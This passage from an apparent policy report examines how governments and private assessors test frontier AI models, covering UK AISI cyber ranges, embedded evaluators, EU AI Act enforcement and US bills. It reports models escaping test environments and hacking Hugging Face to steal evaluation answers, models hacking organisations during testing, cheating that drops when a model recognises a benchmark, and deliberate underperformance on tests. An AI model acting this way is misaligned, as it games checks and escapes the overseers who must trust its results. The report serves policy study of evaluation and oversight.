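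Companies also submit models for testing because it helps their reputation. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and a company that submits its models to a respected institute can tell customers and politicians so. But this motive depends on refusal being embarrassing. The press noticed the missing Mythos test within days, but Anthropic could point to its coordination with the US government, and a company is hard to shame for doing what its own government asks.

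Fear of legislation also gives companies a reason to cooperate. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he went further, telling an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). But for the moment he could only appeal to the companies, as he did in a Cabinet Office press release that day: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

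A British threat to legislate is weak against an American threat, because a bill takes months at least, whereas the US Commerce Department had cut off a model's users in June with a single directive. The September request was apparently only a request, although Butcher calls it an order, and after June Anthropic had every reason to treat it as one. UK AISI had relied on developers' willingness to share, and in September it also needed permission from the US government, which the developers answer to.

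### Whether dependence on goodwill softens the tester

A tester who needs an invitation to see the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Even honest staff might accept a week when they need three, leave out a test the developer would dislike, or describe a bad result mildly. The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. UK AISI is no better off in this respect, even though taxpayers fund it.

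There is no documented case of UK AISI softening a finding to stay on good terms with a developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because most softening would happen before anything was written down, and outsiders would not see it.

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that it has given institutes faster and deeper access than a legal demand would. They are probably right about speed, because UK AISI could ask companies for models as soon as it opened, whereas a bill to give it powers would have spent months in Parliament. It is also plausible that a company that wants a useful test will share early checkpoints and let its engineers answer questions, while one facing a legal demand will hand over only what its lawyers say it must. But Britain has never had such a power, so nobody can compare the two approaches there. Companies could also still volunteer more than the law required.

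An example Narayan used in his October speech counts against relying on goodwill. He argued that the state needs expertise as well as laws, and praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because no one was able to enforce them. But the inspectors also had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, while UK AISI has expertise but no comparable right to access models.

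The events of September do not fit the objection well. UK AISI lost access because it was foreign, and milder reports would not have prevented that. A British statute might not have prevented it either, since an American company could then have faced a British order to share a model and an American directive not to share it abroad. A statute would mainly have made the episode more public, because the company would have had to refuse a legal demand and ministers would have found it harder to avoid discussing the matter in Parliament.

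Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help set requirements for British firms that test AI, so that the national accreditation service could certify those firms, and to do more research on how to verify developers' claims about their systems. This work could continue despite another quarrel with Washington, but it would not give ministers advance warning of a dangerous model, which is what they most need from the institute.

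### Assessors inside the companies

While governments argued over access to models, some private assessors got access to the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

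Anthropic started with METR and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This differs from a few weeks with one model because an assessor who can see how the company works may find a problem that nobody thought to test for.

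Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic did so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early trial of those terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing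 the confidential information.

Anthropic kept its promise not to block the report, but readers have to take much of it on trust. That is a loss because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently. The table at least shows how much is missing, which readers would not learn if a company had trimmed the report without saying so.

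Gyges had rejected the idea a month before the arrangement began. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. Gyges also thought METR too small for the task, and six people is few for a company of Anthropic's size. Gyges was right, too, that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish. But the arrangement looks like a better way of finding things out than Gyges allowed, since outsiders learned from METR's November report about a subject that no test of a finished model could have covered.

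Anthropic says its evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it for money. It also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. EconoTimes reported that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. It is hard for others to confirm the results of a test that only a resident team can run.

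OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter because developers now replace their models every few months, so a warning that appears two months late may concern a model that people have stopped using.

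Private assessors, at least American ones, have another advantage over UK AISI. METR, a nonprofit working under contract, tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic cited the result in the system card of 1 September. Anthropic did not submit the model to UK AISI, even though the UK is a US ally.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, midway through the 17 days, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. The companies made voluntary commitments in the accord, including a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited this pledge when it announced the METR arrangement. Butcher described the accord as self-regulation and noted Trump's view that American developers should largely police themselves. The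 administration's tone soon hardened a little. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

The deadlines came two months later. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which signed an agreement with US CAISI in May, is not one of the six.

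Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for setting the minimum standard its controls must meet, so the first auditors may have to start with criteria agreed with their clients. Anthropic and OpenAI can meet much of the commitment with the assessors they already have. For the other four, the contracts they sign this month will determine how much an auditor may see and publish, and a company that wants little published can look for an auditor who will accept that.

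## What a government evaluation does and what it can establish

Anyone who tests a frontier model, whether a private auditor or a government institute, has to turn a worry into something measurable, for example that the model could help a gang shut down a power company. Nobody can test that directly, so testers build tasks that represent the danger, run the model on them many times, and then judge how far the results apply to the real world. That judgement is the hard part, and it can't be made from the scores alone.

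### From a worry to a score

UK AISI mostly picks risks that bear on national security, and some of these are much easier to test than others. Testers cannot let people make a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work, so in biology they compare the model with scientists on safer tasks. UK AISI has reported that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. A weapon-maker would need all of these skills, but making a weapon takes much more than doing well on these tasks. Tests of cyber-attacks can be much more realistic, because an attack can take place entirely on computers that the testers own.

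The simplest cyber task is a "capture the flag" challenge. Testers hide a string of characters on a vulnerable server, and the model passes if it finds the string. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a recorded talk, explains that grading is very easy because a program only has to compare two strings. But a model that did nine-tenths of the work gets the same zero as one that did nothing, so testers learn little about how far a failed model got.

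UK AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks. Each covers a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Real attackers have to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and divides the attack into 32 steps, so testers can give partial credit.

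In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. UK AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A newspaper could fairly report that the model succeeded 30% of the time, or that it got more than two-thirds of the way on average. Readers would form quite different ideas of the model depending on which figure they saw.

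Before scoring a model, testers have to bring out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model with no tools and one short attempt will look weaker than it is. Testers therefore let it run commands and try again after mistakes, and they decide how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. On The Last Ones and a smaller industrial range, scores rose by roughly the same amount each time testers multiplied the token limit by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens required money but no technical skill, and it improved results by up to 59%.

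A model's refusals can also hide its ability. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. With closed models, they may need the developer to switch off the safeguards.

UK AISI built the software Inspect for this work and made it open source, so anyone may use and alter it for free. A tester gives it a set of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model may work on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Inspect passes the tasks to the model, runs the model's commands in a sealed-off environment and keeps a log that others can check. Because the parts are separate, a tester can change the model and keep everything else the same, as a fair comparison requires. Cyber tests need more preparation because somebody has to build the network under attack, and teams often rewrote large amounts of set-up code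 for each new test. The institute released an extension to standardise this work, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but the results are still of little use if the task was badly chosen.

Evaluators also need to compare a model's score with human performance. UK AISI estimates that an expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and it grades its narrow tasks by the experience they usually require, up to ten years or more. It also calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated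 a doubling time of eight months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one.

These comparisons depend on the human figures, and the 20 hours is an estimate by the people who built the range. If a good expert really needs ten, the same performance by the model would score half as high on that scale.

The staff then report what they found. A developer needs the technical detail so that its engineers can fix a fault, ideally before launch. Ministers need to know how serious the problem is and what they could do about it, which they can't judge from the score alone.

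### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a small network with weak defences. After a model completed it, UK AISI built several tougher networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. Its builders also did not deliberately include a way for an attacker to take it over, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

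The second change is the more interesting one because it makes the range more like a real network. Most network owners have tried to close every route, so an attacker has to find one they overlooked. A model that gets through Zero Energy has likewise found a weakness that the range's builders did not mean to leave, rather than a route planted for it to find.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

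A result of 12 out of 12 is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would achieve it only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also suggests that the network was not simply easy. The phrase "every completed run" needs some care, because a run that broke off for technical reasons would not lower the rate.

Thesis9 describes other limits to the result. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without them. An ordinary customer would first have to get past its refusals. There was also no security team watching the network. At a real company, somebody might notice the intruder and cut it off, although five hours may not be enough time for that outside working hours.

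A mistake in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. This is the most awkward limit because it affects the measurement itself. The time and cost figures are probably the least reliable part of the result, since a model that started from the proper point would have had more to do. The head start weakens the main finding less, because the model still had to get through the rest of a network with no planned way in.

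UK AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network on their own and that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. The evidence supports both conclusions but not a ranking of companies, because the institute has not yet published Zero Energy results for other developers' models.

Some evidence also comes from outside the simulation. In late November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A committee member published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But the figure counts reports rather than confirmed attacks, and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. It also does not show whether any attacker worked the way GPT-6.2 Astra did.

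UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, when customers could already use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI may have learned of the result earlier in private, but outside defenders heard about the test only then. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. Since UK AISI can't hold a model back, it makes sense that it measures the attack and the NCSC, which companies already listen to, tells them to prepare.

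### How long defenders have

Developers of closed models can monitor customers, ban them and withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. Developers lose these options once anybody can download a model's weights, and users can remove most of the remaining safeguards. The delay between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

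UK AISI measured this delay in mid-2026. Its testers matched each new open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. They used 70 of the narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, they averaged ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The table gives the separate comparisons.

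| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row doesn't fit the headline. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier. The figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes only GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. The summary oversimplifies slightly, although the best open model is the one that matters to defenders, since attackers can choose which model to use.

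UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. The testers also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. They checked the narrow-task result using all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models, which makes that result more credible. The claim that the gap has narrowed is harder to check because the 2025 figures come from internal tests.

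A gap in months can also mislead when progress is uneven. The study matched the open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 appeared in June, only two months after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, but stalled around step 11. The institute was careful not to predict that open models would repeat the April jump on the same schedule. UK AISI and US CAISI later tested the open model Kimi K3 together, and the results support that caution. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model's safeguards did not block the attacks.

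Low prices make the shorter delays more worrying. At advertised rates, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker at carrying out attacks, but about seventy runs with it cost as much as one with Opus.

### Why failure proves less than success

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't rule one out. If a model takes over Zero Energy, the testers know that it can do so under the test conditions. If it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed with the tasks, help and number of attempts it was given.

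Even with perfect tasks, a test with few attempts can miss something a model is able to do. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 2% of the time. Testers who ran it ten times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At $85 a run, those attempts would cost $8,500. Failed attempts on a real network might set off an alarm, but the criminal could spread them over a hundred companies.

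Running more attempts won't reveal a capability that the tasks leave out. Testers write tasks for the methods they have thought of, and a model may use a different one. Zero Energy was good at catching this because it gave the models a whole network to search, and they found paths that nobody had placed there. A fixed list of questions is less likely to reveal unexpected methods. The problem is probably worse for biology tests than for cyber tests, because so much of the real work in biology happens at a laboratory bench.

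Weak elicitation has the same effect. UK AISI wrote that its open-weight study probably underestimated the models slightly, because its staff had not tried special methods to improve their performance. "Slightly" is a guess, since nobody can know how much the untried methods would have added. A clean result can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because somebody may build better tools around it a month later or give it ten times as many tokens.

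Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' choices in tests with comparable choices in real use, in long tasks where an agent met a warning or a restriction. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when they are being watched.

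Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling them what the test measured did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the forum user peralice (2026), reports a result closer to the usual fear. The experiment put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice called it very tentative.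 The result fits with Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears, because the added line told the model roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

Both experiments concern how models tend to behave. In tests of ability, the danger is that a model deliberately does badly, because it would look exactly like a model that can't do the task. A failure therefore can't rule out that the model has the ability. A success is stronger evidence, because a model can't take control of a network by faking it.

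A failed attempt to get a model to do something dangerous is still evidence. If skilled testers with a large budget and the safeguards off can't do it, an amateur probably can't either, at least for the next few months. This is often enough for a decision about a release, but not to certify that the model is safe.

### The directors' letter of 29 November

UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, described the same gap in the evidence in a letter sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" the techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

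The directors told him that nobody has good grounds to expect the techniques to work, which is a weaker claim than saying they will fail and much easier to defend. A safeguard that holds in current tests has held only against current models. Future models may be better at getting round it or at recognising the test, and nobody can try a safeguard on a model that doesn't exist yet.

Burnham read two other passages aloud to the committee. In one, the directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the other, they concluded that on the current course AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and again stressed their uncertainty.

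Press coverage was somewhat less cautious. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed to the letter the statement that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript from Byrne, those words are Burnham's own comment between the two quotations. He may well be right, but the words are a prime minister's summary of his advice, and the passages he read out from the institute were more guarded.

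These passages are the directors' judgement, and no single test could have produced them. Zero Energy measures what a finished model can do to a network. Whether a company will keep control of models that help build their own successors depends on what happens inside the company over months. In October, UK AISI had already written in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development itself.

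This is a serious problem for pre-deployment evaluation, because if a developer's own staff use a dangerous model for months before its launch, a test shortly before the launch comes too late for part of the risk. UK AISI's answer in October was to work with developers on better technical practices, without seeking to make any compulsory. On 30 November, Burnham went further and suggested that independent experts who check developers could be based inside the companies.

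### Harms at work that these tests miss

UK AISI studies how people use AI agents and has found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. But its published tests contain very little evidence about what happens to employees when their employer installs an agent.

Bias in hiring is the easiest of these harms to test. A tester can send a model the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the ratings. A government laboratory could already do this, and the British one doesn't mainly because ministers took bias off its list in 2025. The result would not establish whether an employer's finished tool is biased, because the employer adds its own instructions, a cut-off score and perhaps its past hiring decisions. If the finished tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, somebody has to look at the applicants and the job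 to find out why, and the employer holds those records. The tool may also run on a small, cheap model that no safety institute would think of testing.

The ability of the model is often irrelevant to concerns about workplace surveillance. Software can log keystrokes or time a warehouse worker's trips to the toilet without a frontier model. People disagree about whether an employer should collect such data, how long it may keep them and whether the worker can see them. A technical test might even be misleading, because a more accurate monitoring system would score better and intrude further.

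Work intensity is even harder to measure. In a cyber test, the model's success at its task is the warning sign, whereas warehouse software that gets staff to pick more parcels an hour does what the buyer wanted. The harm to staff builds up over months and appears as skipped breaks, strained backs and resignations. To measure it, researchers would have to compare injury and sickness records before and after the software arrived and ask staff how the work has changed. Even good figures would not settle how fast is too fast, and a safety institute's engineers have no special authority to decide that.

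## Bodies with legal power over AI developers

When UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its hardest simulated network, it published the result and left any further action to OpenAI and the NCSC. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could act on such a finding itself. It has a legal right to examine advanced models through its AI Office. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

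These powers come from the AI Act and apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The act's rules for employers who use AI are separate. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyber-attacks and loss of control over a model. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The later deadline matters little for the leading models because they are newer.

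### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can begin by asking a developer for the technical documents that the act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the article that grants this power.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

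Under a regulation in force since 10 August 2026, that access can cover the model's weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to alter the model's state during a test, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and more. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which would suit testers whose questions draw on state secrets. UK AISI has none of these rights.

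The same regulation could make good testers harder to find. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with the companies whose models the Commission would most want to test. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

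Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then order a developer to comply with the act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a risk, but not before it orders a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before it closes the matter.

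All these demands are "requests" under the act, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

This ceiling applies whether a developer breaks the act's rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text has no such tier. With a lower ceiling, a company that expected a bad result might find it cheaper to refuse the test.

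Developers do not need a licence to release a model in Europe, and the Commission normally acts only after release. It can stop a release in advance only if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. In that case, it may make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the act and keep the model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

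### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's safety practices with the company, as its "first tool of choice". It planned to use its formal powers only when these discussions were not enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

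The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had received a request by 1 September. Christoph had recommended a similar approach in May, arguing that broad early questioning would make supervision routine, while an office that waited for a disaster would look reactive.

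The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and reminded them that it could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission.

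*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. There is no documented fine, recall or compulsory evaluation so far.

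A formal case would probably depend on whether the act covers the incidents at all, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. One of the models that hacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale when it escaped, OpenAI will find it hard to claim the exemption for it.

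If the companies' lawyers win that argument, the AI Office will be able to inspect a finished model, including its weights, but do little about an accident during its development. That would be a serious gap, since UK AISI warned in October that risks increasingly emerge at that stage.

Even a strong case would take time. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases under the law led to a fine in the first year. Getting OpenAI and Anthropic to agree to binding commitments on how they contain their models would be quicker than a fine and probably more useful.

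### Too few people for the powers

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models, about one for each company that received a request in August. UK AISI, which can't compel anyone, has over 100 technical staff.

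The office is adding staff, though reports differ on when they will arrive. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 people in the two units responsible for regulation and advanced models, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The research group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

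The shortage affects some powers more than others. A small team can send out questionnaires, and the company has to do most of the work to answer them. Evaluating a model from the inside takes specialists who can work with its weights and build their own tests. The office would need several such teams if two companies had accidents in the same month, as happened in July.

### South Korea: the ministry holds the powers

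South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's AI safety institute no power over companies. Under Article 12, the institute studies risks, develops evaluation methods and helps with the act's safety duties, but the article does not entitle its researchers to demand a model from a company.

Article 32 of the act requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to report to the minister on how they do it. Under Article 40, the minister can send officials to investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The act has no procedure for approving a model before its release.

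A company that defies such an order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. That sum is negligible for a frontier developer. The order itself might still embarrass a Korean company that sells to the government, but it gives the minister little influence over a foreign company.

### The United States: three proposals and a leak

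No federal law gives US officials the right to test a model before release. US CAISI depends on agreements, and the September White House accord is voluntary. Yet the export control directive to Anthropic in June showed that the government could already stop a model, though under rules that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, which the publication Transformer released in December 2026, reports that three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

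Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer can't know in advance which result would get its model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It is the only one of the three that amounts to licensing, so it depends most on having enough examiners.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the three proposals, only this one would clearly cover accidents like those of July, because the evaluators could monitor models before they are finished. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current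 pace developers would release several generations of models in that time.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

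The court requirement has some merit because a judge would protect a developer against an official who wanted to block a model for political reasons. The problem is the word "imminent", because an evaluation can show that a model is able to take over a company's network, but almost never that somebody is about to use it for that. The government could therefore have a result as strong as Zero Energy and still lose in court.

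State laws require less, but they are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

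These laws require developers to publish descriptions of their own tests. In Illinois, an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but a company that promised little may pass easily.

The table compares who tests and who may stop a release.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who may block a release, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer; the AI Office or its appointed experts | The Commission, by urgent order; after release it can restrict or recall a model |
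| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | The developer | No approval procedure; the minister can order a company to end a breach |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Proposed | Evaluations under a new regulator | The federal government, if it finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Proposed | Evaluations under a new regulator | The federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The federal government, if it finds a model dangerous |
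| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | Under revision | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force; the others from January 2027 | The developer; in Illinois, auditors check from 2028 | No approval procedure |

### The British law that never came

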